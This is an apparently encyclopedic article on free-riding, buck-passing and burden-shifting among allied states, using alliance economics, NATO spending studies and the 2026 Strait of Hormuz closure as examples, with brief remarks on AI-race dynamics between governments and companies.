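# Free-riding and burden-shifting among states that share a risk

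## What do free-riding and burden-shifting mean between states?

States that share a danger often have to pay for protection together, and they often do it badly. A state free-rides when it pays less than it would have paid alone because others are paying. It shifts the burden when it arranges for a partner to bear the cost. Economists and political scientists have studied both mainly in military alliances, but the same reasoning applies to pollution limits, United Nations dues and, in recent years, the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

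The Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is an example. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait, which Iran closed with drones and naval mines after the United States and Israel attacked it early in the year. President Trump urged the countries that benefit from the strait to guard it, but Germany, Spain and Italy declined to send ships (ABP Live, *Trump’s Hormuz Push Falls Flat As Allies Refuse Warship Call*). Britain and France planned a mine-clearing mission, and more than a dozen countries offered assets, but the force was to sail only after a peace (Gulf News, *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*). *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol* (McLeary and Webber, 2026) reports that in late July the United States was still pressing Britain and France to lead a coalition, and the allies still wanted a ceasefire first. Meanwhile, American warships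 escorted ships through the strait. By November, the US military counted about 1.7 billion barrels of crude moved under its protection since the summer, as relayed by Israel National News in *US CENTCOM*.

### Who pays, and whether anyone does

An open strait is close to what economists call a public good, which is a benefit that no member of a group can deny to the others and that one member's use does not reduce for the rest. Once minesweepers have cleared a lane, any tanker can use it, and importers that sent no ships still get cheaper oil. A naval escort is less public, since its commander chooses which vessels to protect and can protect only so many at once. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), the starting point for most later work on the subject, requires only one of the two properties for a collective good, and notes that the "public" in an alliance consists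 of states. *Do Allies Really Free Ride?* (Lanoszka, 2015) objects that alliances have neither property, because an alliance can leave an outsider undefended and a division that guards one border cannot guard another. The temptation to rely on others should therefore vary with the kind of protection.

A state free-rides when it benefits from a joint effort but contributes less than it would if the others did not contribute. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (1987) found that the meaning of the charge was still unclear more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser, and Lanoszka made the same complaint in 2015. If free-riding means contributing nothing, he observes, no ally does it, because every ally spends something on defence. If it means contributing less than a fair share, someone has to define what is fair, and the measure alone cannot show whether a state spends little because it feels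 little threat.

Suppose three states use a mined strait and a minesweeper costs 60 million dollars. One ship would be worth 100 million to the largest state and 70 million to each of the other two, so any of them would buy it if it were sure the others would not. If the largest state buys it, the other two can use the cleared lane without paying. They are free-riding, and the largest state bears a disproportionate burden because it pays the whole cost but receives about 42 per cent of the benefit. Now suppose a second ship would be worth another 30 million to the largest state and 20 million to each of the others. Its total value to the group would be 70 million, which is more than it costs, but no state would buy it alone because none would get 60 million of benefit from it. The result is underprovision, which means that the states supply less than the amount that would give the group the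 greatest net gain.

Burden-shifting is a wider term than free-riding. It covers any act that makes the cost of a shared task fall on another state, whether or not the task then gets done. Olson and Zeckhauser give an example of each outcome from the 1960s. Many UN members, especially small ones, failed to pay their quotas, and the United States took on the burden, its contribution rising until it threatened the organisation's independence. NATO's members agreed on the number of army divisions they needed but failed to supply them year after year. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a related distinction. When everyone holds back and the good is never produced, the group has a free rider problem but no actual free riders, because there is nothing to ride on.

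In American policy debates, "burden-shifting" also has a more favourable sense. Advocates of a smaller US military role use it to mean an open policy of letting allies take over their own defence with little or no American help (Defense Priorities, 2025). The policy still moves a cost onto the allies, who may or may not accept it.

Buck-passing is a form of burden-shifting in which a state facing a common threat stays back in the hope that another state will confront it. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990), whose main example is the response to Germany in the 1930s, gives two motives. A state may want to avoid the cost of confronting the threat, or it may expect to come out stronger while the others exhaust themselves in the fight. A state with the second motive wants more than a free benefit, because it also hopes to gain from the others' losses. The state left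 to deal with the threat need not be a friend. E-International Relations' *Not So Bad After All* reads the American withdrawal from Afghanistan as passing the problem of the Taliban to the country's neighbours, including Iran.

### What a defaulting state does

How a state defaults depends on the kind of promise it made. A contribution commitment is a promise to supply money, forces, staff or knowledge. Britain made one in May 2026, when its defence minister pledged a warship, fighter jets, mine-hunting drones and £115 million to the Hormuz mission. A state defaults on such a promise by doing too little, such as paying late or in part, or sending equipment that nobody needs. Other members can usually find the shortfall by reading budgets and counting ships, though they may disagree about which contributions count.

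A restraint commitment is a promise to forgo something profitable, such as selling sensitive machinery or training a dangerous AI model. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats these as "constraint cases", with limits on pollution as its example. A state defaults by doing what it promised not to do. If it makes the sale, it still enjoys whatever safety the others' restraint produces, and it may also win the customer they turned away. Outsiders may have trouble seeing this, because a secret sale comes to light only if somebody is looking for it, while an unpaid subscription shows up in the accounts.

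Some commitments are contingent, meaning that a state promises to act only if a stated event occurs. The usual example is a mutual defence treaty. Nobody can observe a default before the event, so the promise can look sound for decades. Lanoszka notes that when the crisis comes, an ally may fail to mobilise, or may join the campaign under restrictions that keep its troops out of the worst fighting while others take the casualties.

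The British and French mission is also conditional, and would begin only once the worst of the danger has passed. A French rear admiral said in October that his country's mine-clearing ships and drones were ready to go. Neither government has broken its word as long as the war continues, but the wording of a promise can shift burdens even when every party keeps it. Here, whoever protects shipping before the peace does the most dangerous part of the work.

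### Racing, incapacity and disagreement

States tend to call a partner that does not do its part a free rider, but the term is often wrong, and it is probably most misleading in an arms race. A free rider wants others to keep spending on the common task, whereas a state in a race wants to be ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and language models play a simple simulated AI race between two companies. In each round, each company chooses either safe development, which moves it one step forward at a cost, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps but raises its own risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader takes a prize, or the companies split it if they are tied. Within a single round, unsafe development always has the higher payoff (2.4 against 1.0 if the other company plays safe, and 2.0 against 0.6 if it does not), so the accumulating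 risk of a setback is the only reason to choose safe development.

Neither company in this game relies on the other to pay for safety. A company's caution protects only itself, and affects its rival only by making the cautious company easier to beat. The prize is also the opposite of a public good, because when one company wins it, the other normally can't have it. Something similar could happen between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Officials who thought this way would be spending heavily, so it would be strange to call them free-riders.

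*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes free-riding on others' safety investment from competitive pressure that erodes safety directly, but both can influence the same government. A government that spends little on safety research saves money, may hope to use other countries' results, and releases its next system sooner. An observer who sees only the small safety budget cannot tell which of the two led to it.

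Some states don't contribute because they can't. When asked about an EU naval mission to Hormuz, Ireland's prime minister said his country had no offensive military capacity of that sort (Fox News, *Multiple allies decline US calls for Strait of Hormuz support*). Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue more generally in *On Compliance* that states that fall short of a treaty have often made no deliberate decision to violate it. That seems right as a warning against assuming intent, but incapacity can itself result from earlier free-riding. A government that let its navy shrink for thirty years because an ally had a large one is now truly unable to send ships.

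Honest disagreement about the task is the hardest of the three to distinguish from free-riding, because states can use the same words for both. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that nobody had consulted Berlin before the strikes on Iran and that there had never been a joint decision to fight. His defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said "This is not our war" and asked what a handful of European frigates could do that the US Navy could not, as the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Not our war’*. Merz's objections and Pistorius's first remark dispute the task. Pistorius's question about frigates may have been a sincere military judgement, but a free rider would also think that the big ally will do the job anyway, so one more small contribution changes nothing. Europe badly needed the strait open, having cut its purchases of Russian energy, but Germany objected to a war to open it and to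 bearing the burden of a crisis that it blamed partly on the state now asking for help.

A remedy has to fit the reason a state isn't doing its share. Threats and penalties might move a free rider, but they won't help a government that has no ships and needs money, equipment or training. A government that doubts the danger needs evidence, or a different task. A government racing a rival will hold back only if it can see the rival holding back too, or if it comes to think the prize isn't worth the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) bases its hope for cooperation on the leading AI nations coming to understand how a race could harm them.

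The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to look at what a state does when its partners' effort changes. A free rider should cut back as they do more and step in when they stop. Olson and Zeckhauser mention a counter-example from 1941 to 1944, when American mobilisation gave Britain more and more allied strength but the British war effort did not fall. A state that is simply too poor should not respond to its partners either way. The test is less reliable when a protector withdraws, because the danger itself grows, and a state that had sincerely thought the danger small may change its mind, do more, and be mistaken for a free rider.

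Other evidence can help show whether a government's objections are sincere. Objections are more credible if the government raised them before anyone asked it for money than if it raised them afterwards. A state that quietly pays to protect its own ships can hardly claim that shipping is safe. Offering to cover a government's costs is also informative, because one that lacked only the means should accept, while one with another reason for staying out will find fault with the offer. If the fighting ends, the Hormuz mission will provide a fairly clean test. The European governments meant what they said about the ceasefire if their minehunters then sail, but the American complaint will look much stronger if a new condition appears.

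### Why states differ from taxpayers

The residents of a town could all try to free-ride on street lighting, so the town taxes them to pay for it. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, writes that the most persuasive justification of the state is that, without it, people would fail to provide themselves with certain public goods. States have no such authority above them. According to Chayes and Chayes, international law cannot bind a state without its consent, so a government that expects to lose from a rule can decline to sign. Chayes and Chayes also conclude, more hopefully, that because states must consent, a treaty normally reflects the interests of those that joined it. Disagreement is therefore a better excuse for staying out of an agreement than for breaking one.

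The groups are also small, which makes cooperation easier. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project would fail without him, while among a thousand each would try to "lay the whole burden on others" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). An alliance of a dozen or so governments is much closer in size to the two neighbours. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expect its members to make real sacrifices, but smaller ones than would be best for the group.

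But the states are very unequal in size. In the 1964 figures that Olson and Zeckhauser use, the United States produced three-fifths of the combined output of the fourteen NATO members listed, and more than a thousand times as much as Luxembourg. An American default would have ended the common defence, just as Hume's project fails if one of the two neighbours defaults. Luxembourg was more like one of the thousand villagers, because its default would not have changed anyone's safety. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, this inequality means that large members tend to pay more than their share. Depending on a large member also carries a risk that taxpayers do not face. Lanoszka points out that if a weak state leaves its defence to a great power, its protector may strike a bargain with another great power at its expense, and he gives Taiwan as the example.

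## Why does a state pay too little for something it wants?

The three states in the minesweeper example did not buy the second ship because each compared the ship's price with its own benefit and ignored the benefit to the other two. In their 1966 model, Olson and Zeckhauser applied this comparison to a good that states can buy in any quantity, such as military strength.

### What each ally decides to spend

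A government in the model weighs each extra unit of defence against whatever else the money would buy. The first units are worth far more to it than they cost, and each later one is worth a little less. The government stops when one more unit would be worth exactly what it costs, which economists describe as marginal benefit equalling marginal cost. That is the right place to stop for a country without allies. In an alliance, the next unit would also benefit the partners, but the government paying for it has no reason to count their gain.

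Allies' spending lowers the amount further. If a state's allies spend 80 on forces that also protect it, the effect is much the same as giving it 80 worth of defence. A government that is 80 richer usually wants somewhat more defence and somewhat more of everything else. Because the whole gift comes as defence, the government cuts its own military budget and spends the savings elsewhere. Olson and Zeckhauser draw this response as a reaction curve, which shows how much a state would spend for each amount its allies might spend. Where two allies' curves cross, neither has a reason to change its spending, and the alliance is in equilibrium.

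Take a larger state with an income of 200 and a smaller one with an income of 150. Defence costs 1 per unit, and both states enjoy every unit that either of them buys. Each state's welfare is

√(own consumption × total defence)

where own consumption is the income it has left after paying for defence. With this formula, a state does best by dividing whatever it has equally between consumption and defence. Alone, the larger state would spend 100 on defence and the smaller one 75. As allies, each counts the other's spending as part of what it has, and the reaction curves are:

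larger state's payment = (200 − smaller state's payment) ÷ 2

smaller state's payment = (150 − larger state's payment) ÷ 2

For each extra unit of defence that one ally buys, the other buys half a unit less. Both equations hold only when the larger state pays 83.3 and the smaller one pays 33.3. The smaller state has 150 of its own and gets 83.3 of defence free from the larger one, for a total of 233.3. It wants half of that, 116.7, to be defence, so it buys the missing 33.3.

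The alliance therefore has 116.7 units of defence. Each ally has bought defence until one more unit is worth exactly the 1 it costs. That unit would be worth 2 to the two allies together, so they should keep buying until their combined value for the next unit falls to 1. With this formula, a state values the next unit at its own consumption divided by total defence, so the two values add up to 1 when the allies' combined consumption equals their spending on defence. They reach that point by spending half their joint income of 350, which buys 175 units.

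The two states are still better off as allies than apart. By the welfare formula, the larger state scores 100 alone and the smaller one 75, but each scores 116.7 in the alliance because it has more protection and more money left over. Both would do better still if they contributed more. If the larger state paid 110 and the smaller one 65, for example, they would have the full 175 units, and their scores would rise to about 125 and 122.

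But the two states could not rely on such a bargain to hold by itself. If the larger state paid its 110, the smaller one would do best by paying 20 instead of 65. If the smaller state paid its 65, the larger one would do best by paying 67.5 instead of 110. The smaller state would have good reason to refuse a split of the 175 in proportion to income, even though that sounds fairer. It would have to pay 75, which would lower its score to 114.6, slightly less than it gets when the alliance buys too little.

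Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that appeals to duty are irrelevant, because national interest explains both the small allies' low contributions and the large allies' high ones. They would instead change the incentives, for example with a formula that divides the cost of every additional unit among the members.

### Why the burden falls on the state that values the good most

The larger state in the example has 57 per cent of the two states' combined income and pays 71 per cent of the cost. This takes 42 per cent of its income, while the smaller state gives up 22 per cent. The larger state began with 50 more than the smaller one, but after both have paid, they have the same amount left to consume.

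Olson and Zeckhauser explain the imbalance with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In their starkest version, the amount of defence a country wants does not depend on its income. Big Atlantis wants more defence than Little Atlantis does. Once Big Atlantis has bought what it wants, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought for itself, so it pays nothing.

The imbalance is milder if countries want more defence as they grow richer, but it does not disappear. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and income per head, and pays exactly twice as much. Both countries enjoy the same total defence, but an extra unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people. Since the unit costs the same in both places, Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy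 less, so the proportional split will not last.

A "larger" state in this model is one that values the good more, and income is only one reason it might. A state on the enemy's border may value defence more than an equally rich state far away. Olson and Zeckhauser infer that if two allies have equal incomes, the one more worried about the common enemy will bear a share of the cost even greater than its share of the benefit.

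Olson and Zeckhauser think that the small ally usually has the better bargaining position, even though the large ally could threaten to stop paying. The large state would hurt itself most by withholding its forces, and even if the threat worked, it could expect only a small extra contribution from a small partner. Nobody would have believed an American threat to cut defence to nothing unless Europe contributed more, because on American assumptions about the Soviet Union, the United States would have lost its independence. Signing a treaty weakens the large state's bargaining position further, because it promises to defend the others while the treaty normally leaves open how the members will share the cost.

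### When allies do not cut back

How much a state cuts its own defence effort when an ally provides more depends on how much of an extra unit of income it would spend on defence. In the example with incomes of 200 and 150, a state would spend half, so it cuts its own effort by half a unit for each unit of free protection. Little Atlantis, in the starkest version, would spend none, so it cuts its effort by a full unit. A state that would spend all of the extra income on defence does not cut back at all.

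Olson and Zeckhauser expect governments to behave in this last way, or nearly so, in all-out war or exceptional insecurity, and they use this to explain Britain's undiminished effort between 1941 and 1944. A country fighting for survival wants all the strength it can get, so it keeps up its own effort even when its allies contribute. Extreme danger removes the tendency towards a disproportionate burden, but not underprovision. Each ally still compares the cost of the next unit with its own benefit alone, so even allies that supply a great deal may supply less than would be best for them together.

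In peacetime the bare model exaggerates free-riding. In the example, the smaller state pays nothing once its income falls to half of the larger state's. In the 1964 figures that Olson and Zeckhauser use, American output was more than six times that of West Germany, the next largest member of NATO. If every ally had shared the preferences in the example, the United States would have paid for everything. But West Germany spent 5.5 per cent of its output on defence, and even Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent.

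Part of the explanation may be that a small country can buy a good deal of conventional strength with the first few per cent of its income, before it has to call up a large part of its population. A more general explanation is private by-products, which are benefits that a contribution brings only to the contributor and that its allies' spending cannot provide. Portugal is the clearest case in Olson and Zeckhauser's article. It was one of the poorest members of NATO, but it spent 7.7 per cent of its output on defence in 1964, a larger share than any ally except the United States. It was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war that American troops in Germany would not fight for it.

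Olson and Zeckhauser reason that if private purposes make states spend more, an alliance whose members distrust one another may have larger forces than a harmonious one. Allies may arm partly because they fear a future conflict with each other, and those weapons also strengthen the alliance against the common enemy. In the version of the study published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they write that the tendencies towards underprovision and a disproportionate burden grow stronger "the more complete the unity of purpose among the allies". They advise the United States not to hope for too much unity, since it "might prove extremely expensive".

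The argument is sound about the size of the forces, but those forces make the alliance safer only if it can use them. Olson and Zeckhauser concede that quarrelling allies coordinate badly, and that beyond some point dissension will ruin any organisation. *Reconsidering publicness in alliance defence expenditures* (2010) models defence spending as giving public benefits when allies have common interests and are committed to each other, and private benefits when they lack both. If that is right, disunity can raise budgets while reducing the part that protects other allies. Portuguese battalions in Angola would have been of little use in a war in central Europe unless Lisbon was willing and able to bring them home.

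### Defence with several products

Later economists made private by-products part of the theory. In their joint-product model, a defence budget produces several things at once, and allies can share some of them more easily than others. Shimizu (2015), in *Economics of Alliances*, presents the model as a generalisation of Olson and Zeckhauser's, and Sandler and Murdoch (2000) explain it plainly in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*.

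Nuclear deterrence is the most public of these products. A believable threat to retaliate can cover eighteen allies as well as it covers fifteen, and the nuclear power can hardly withhold it from a neighbour if an attack there would damage the nuclear power's own territory or kill its own troops. Protection by conventional forces is less public because, as in Lanoszka's objection, troops on one border cannot guard another. Other products serve only the state that pays for them. Sandler and Murdoch's examples include British counter-terrorism operations in Northern Ireland, the British garrison in the Falkland Islands, and the Greek and Turkish forces facing each other in Cyprus.

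How much the allies free-ride then depends on what share of the total benefit is excludable, meaning that the state providing it can keep it from others. If the share is small, the model gives results like Olson and Zeckhauser's. If it is large, even a small state has to pay for its own protection, because no other state will. Each ally's burden should then depend less on the size of its economy and more closely match the benefits it receives. Underprovision should also shrink, since each state receives more of the value of what it buys. Allies can then manage with loose arrangements, because tight joint control would correct little waste.

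The models also imply different rules for admitting members. Where protection is purely public, an alliance can accept every friendly state, because covering one more costs nothing. Where troops matter, a newcomer with a long exposed border thins everyone else's defence and should bring extra forces to compensate. But a newcomer in the right place can save money. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries of equal size in a row, where guarding each side of a square costs 1. Separately they pay 4 each, or 12 in all. As allies they guard only the 8 outer sides, which costs 8. The middle country can bargain for a large share of the 4 saved, because the other two share no border and would save nothing without it.

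A change of strategy can therefore change who pays, even if no ally becomes richer or more frightened. NATO at first relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which was nearly a pure public good. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", a doctrine of answering an attack in proportion, with conventional forces first if possible. Sandler and Murdoch argue that European armies and American missiles then had to work together and could no longer replace each other, so the temptation to free-ride should have fallen. In *Economics of alliances*, Sandler and Hartley (2001) likewise attribute the way allies share burdens to doctrine, weapons technology, perceived threats and membership.

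The joint-product model fits the fact that small allies do spend something, which the bare model often does not. But the joint-product model is also harder to refute, because an economist who sees a small state spending heavily can always suppose that the state gets some private benefit. The model is informative only when somebody works out the excludable share of the benefits beforehand, from the doctrine and the weapons, and then checks the budgets against it.

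### Totals, best efforts and weakest links

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the allies' efforts add up and one state's contribution can replace another's, but many tasks do not work that way. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes tasks by how contributions combine. In a summation task, such as reducing pollution of a shared sea, only the total counts. In a best-shot task, only the largest effort counts. If several countries look for a vaccine and one finds it, the others' unfinished attempts add nothing. In a weakest-link task, only the smallest effort counts. A low island ringed with dykes will flood at the lowest stretch, however high the owners of the other stretches have built.

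The same three states can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Suppose a keen state values a shared good at 60 times the natural logarithm of the amount supplied, a middling state at 30 times, and a reluctant state at 10 times. Each further unit is therefore worth less than the one before, and its value to the keen state is 60 divided by the amount already there. If a unit costs 1, a state providing for itself would stop when the next unit is worth only 1, which is at 60 units for the keen state, 30 for the middling state and 10 for the reluctant state.

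| Task | Amount supplied | Who pays | Best amount for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 60 | The keen state pays 60 | 100 |
| Best-shot | 60 (or 30) | The keen state pays 60 (or the middling state pays 30) | 100 |
| Weakest-link | 10 at most | Each state pays 10 | 33.3 |

The summation result is the same as in the Big and Little Atlantis example. Once the keen state has bought 60 units, the next one is worth half its price to the middling state and a sixth of its price to the reluctant state, so neither buys any. The next unit is worth 100/60, or about 1.67 times its price, to the three states together, so they would gain by buying up to 100 units.

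The best-shot task usually has the same outcome, with the keen state making all the effort. But it also has a second equilibrium, in which the keen state free-rides. Suppose the middling state has already made an effort of 30. In a summation task, the keen state would contribute another 30 to bring the total to 60, and the middling state, expecting that, would not have contributed at all. In a best-shot task, no state can add to another's effort. The keen state would have to contribute the full 60 to raise the result from 30 to 60. That improvement is worth only about 42 to it, so it does better to accept the 30. Each state would rather the other acted, and may bring this about by holding back convincingly. If the keen state does this, the group ends up with 30 units instead of 60. If both hold back, the group may get nothing until one gives in.

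In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in experiments where players decided in turn. In theory, players would free-ride most in the best-shot game and least in the weakest-link game, and the results strongly confirmed this. The order of moves matters because a player who goes first in a best-shot game can contribute nothing and leave the problem to the next player. A government can rarely make its refusal so final, so the experiments are probably better evidence for the ranking of the tasks than for how often states would free-ride.

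### Unwilling states in weakest-link tasks

If the reluctant state maintains one stretch of the dyke and will build it no higher than 10, the others also stop at 10, because any extra height on their stretches would be wasted. Each unit of height now costs the group 3, because every state has to add it to its own stretch. Their combined value for the next unit is still 100 divided by the height, which equals 3 at a height of 33.3, more than three times the height they build.

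The reluctant state holds everyone else back, but it pays more because the others are paying, whereas a free rider would pay less. If its neighbours built nothing, its own stretch would be useless and it would build nothing either. It matches them up to 10 and then stops because a higher dyke isn't worth the cost to it. Hirshleifer missed this limit in a diagram in his original article and published a short correction two years later. In the corrected diagram, each party has a maximum that it will contribute, however much more the others produce. Beyond the lower of two parties' maximums, one can gain only at the expense of the other.

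The remedies for free-riding don't work well here. The keen state could threaten to build less unless its neighbour builds more, but lowering its own stretch below 10 would flood them both, and the keen state has much more to lose. Setting a good example by building to 60 would achieve nothing. The reluctant state needs compensation, because going from 10 to 33.3 would cost it 23.3 and bring it benefits worth only 12. It would need at least 11.3 to agree. The keen state could easily afford that, since it would gain about 49 from the same change after paying for its own stretch.

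Suppose the keen state refunds 70 per cent of what the reluctant state spends on its dyke. The middling state would stop at 30 without help, just short of the goal, so the keen state also refunds 10 per cent of that state's costs. With these refunds, all three want a height of 33.3, and all three are better off than they were at 10. An unconditional cash gift would not have the same effect, because the reluctant state in this example wants the same height whatever its income. If a state wants a higher dyke but cannot afford one, an unconditional gift might be enough, and a rich neighbour can sometimes gain by giving it.

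Everybody in the example knows which stretch is lowest. But states often do not know each other's costs, and then help may be useful in more than one place. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) studies weakest-link tasks in which each player knows only its own costs. It shows that making even one player's costs likely to be lower benefits every player.

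States may also fall short of 10. A height of 4 is stable too if each state expects the others to stop there, because building higher alone would be pointless. Each state is willing to build higher but lacks assurance that the others will, so none is free-riding. Inspecting the neighbours' dykes might do more good than a subsidy or a threat.

Inequality between states helps in a summation task and hurts in a weakest-link task. If the three states valued the good equally, at 33.3 times the logarithm each, a summation task would yield only 33.3 units out of the ideal 100, because no state would value the good enough to provide more. A weakest-link task would also yield 33.3, but there that is the best amount for the group. With values of 60, 30 and 10, the summation task does better and the weakest-link task much worse. A group with one very concerned member can therefore get a good deal done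 if that member is able to do the work for everyone, but if every member has to do its own part, the result depends on the least concerned.

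## Do allies free-ride in practice?

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, larger allies spend a bigger share of their income on the common task than smaller ones, and every ally spends less when its partners spend more. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on NATO. The evidence that larger allies spend a bigger share has weakened since 1966. There is better evidence that allies cut back when others spend more, though the cuts seem to be small and slow.

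### Do larger members pay a larger share?

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964, and then by the share of output they spent on defence. The rank correlation between the two orders was .490. It would be 1 if every larger economy spent a larger share, and near 0 if the two orders were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a correlation this high less than one time in twenty. With different data for 1960, the correlation was .635.

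Olson and Zeckhauser ran a similar test on the United Nations, which sets a quota for each member. Among 97 members in 1961, the correlation between the size of a member's economy and how fully it met its quota was .404. They found this striking because even small states had a private reason to pay, since a member that fell behind could lose prestige and membership rights. The evidence on foreign aid was less clear. In 1960, donors with larger national incomes gave a larger share of their income, with a correlation of .770, but other data for 1962 gave a correlation of only .439. With 12 donors, that was slightly too low to rule out chance, and they withheld judgement.

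These correlations fit the theory, but they could have other causes. Large allies might spend more because their people are richer, for example. When Olson and Zeckhauser held income per head constant for NATO, the link between size and defence share did not weaken. They reported no such check for the UN, where small economies were often poor, so some members may have been unable to pay.

The NATO result also depends heavily on which countries are included. Leaving the United States out of Olson and Zeckhauser's table lowers the correlation to about .36, which is too low to be significant with 13 countries. Leaving out Portugal, which was fighting a war in Angola, raises it to about .73.

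According to the Cato Institute (2023), a think tank critical of US alliance commitments, the United States has accounted for an average of about 36 per cent of allied GDP since roughly 1960 but more than 61 per cent of allied defence spending. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, argue that such figures cannot establish free-riding, because large states have wider interests. The United States has troops in 150 countries and about 80 per cent of the world's aircraft carriers, whereas Denmark has no strategic interests beyond the North Atlantic and north-west Europe. The United States would therefore spend a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if NATO did not exist.

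The correlation has also weakened. Plümper and Neumayer cite Sandler and Forbes (1980), who put it at .319 for 1960 and .099 for 1975. They also cite Oneal and Diehl (1994), who found, after taking account of Soviet spending and other influences, that size still mattered after 1967, but much less than before.

### Do allies keep pace with one another?

To get round the problem of wider interests, Plümper and Neumayer looked at how fast military budgets grew. America's global role explains why its budget was large, but it is less likely to explain why the budget grew faster in some years than in others. For each of twelve allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how much faster military spending grew for each extra percentage point of growth in American military spending. They did the same for growth in Soviet military spending in years when it outpaced American growth. They also allowed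 for the growth of the ally's economy and its involvement in wars.

They then added the two responses together. An ally with a total of 1 or more had done its part, either by keeping pace with the United States or by answering Soviet increases that the United States had not matched. They counted a lower total as free-riding.

| Ally | Response to US growth | Response to Soviet growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
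| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

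Only Portugal passed, and it would have failed if the test had covered only its years as a democracy. West Germany's result is uncertain because it passed in a variant that left out the main years of the Vietnam War. The other ten failed in every variant.

Free-riding was barely correlated with the size of an ally's economy (0.10), but it did depend on geography. Leaving Portugal aside, allies free-rode less if they bordered a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, and free-riding increased with the distance between an ally's capital and Moscow. Turkey is an exception, since it bordered the Soviet Union but comes near the bottom of the table. These results weaken Olson and Zeckhauser's theory less than they seem to, because in their model a hostile neighbour can raise an ally's share just as a large economy can.

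A total of 1 is a demanding standard, though. In the model, a free rider cuts its spending when its ally spends more, and only Turkey, Belgium, the Netherlands and France clearly did that when American spending grew. Norway hardly reacted to American spending growth, but it raised its own spending by about half a percent for each percent of Soviet growth. Plümper and Neumayer still count it as a free rider. A government that increases its budget more slowly than a superpower may be relying on the superpower, or it may think it is doing enough.

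The test also doesn't account for how much each ally was spending at the start. Britain has the lowest total in the table, although in 1964 it spent a larger share of its output on defence than any member except the United States and Portugal. It was giving up its empire in these years, so its budget could grow slowly for reasons unrelated to NATO. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge the opposite error, in which an ally that began with a very small budget could pass the test by matching American growth and still leave most of the work to others.

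Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, used a definition closer to the model's, in which an ally free-rides if it spends less when the others spend more. They studied 27 allies over three periods, the longest from 1975 to 2021, and gave more weight to spending by allies whose capitals were close together. Earlier work of this kind, such as George and Sandler's *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, had also found free-riding, but Kuokštytė and Kuokštis objected that it neglected how much each year's budget depends on the previous year's. A government that already employs soldiers and has ordered ships cannot quickly change what it spends.

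Accounting for this reduced the estimated immediate reaction to about a third. When all the other allies spent 1 per cent more, a member cut its own spending by about 0.016 per cent in the same year, compared with 0.046 per cent in the older type of model. But the cuts continued in later years, and if the others' increase was permanent, they reached a cumulative 0.21 to 0.31 per cent over 15 years, depending on the period studied.

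The main finding held when Kuokštytė and Kuokštis left out the United States, gave American spending extra weight, or took account of Russian spending. Something they did not measure may still have moved the allies' budgets in opposite directions, and they describe their approach as only one way to capture free-riding.

### Why do the studies disagree?

*Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of GDP free-ride. The Statecraft Lab (2021), a research group where Alley worked, called free-riding based on economic weight unusual and suggested that alliance security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that members bargain over who pays.

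This contradicts Kuokštytė and Kuokštis less than it appears to. Alley asked whether small members free-ride because they are small, while Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimated the average reaction of one alliance's members, whatever their size. Both could be right if large and small allies cut back to a similar degree, and Plümper and Neumayer's results also suggest they do. The samples also differ, since many of Alley's alliances had nothing like the American nuclear guarantee and their members therefore had less protection to free-ride on.

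Allies' free-riding in wartime also seems to depend on what they can get without contributing. Elias collected 144 US requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. When the United States asked them to contribute to security for the whole alliance, they free-rode about 45 per cent of the time, and the likelihood depended on whether it could exclude them from the benefit. An ally's failure to contribute is easier to recognise from its response to an explicit request than from its budget, although a government in Saigon or Kabul may sometimes have refused because it thought the request was a mistake.

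Free-riding also varies with the kind of spending. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, found that between 1991 and 2022 allies free-rode most on equipment, less on operations and maintenance, and still less on personnel. One possible reason is that an ally can lend its aircraft in a crisis, while soldiers' wages also support jobs at home. Estimates of free-riding based on total spending depend on how that spending is divided among these categories.

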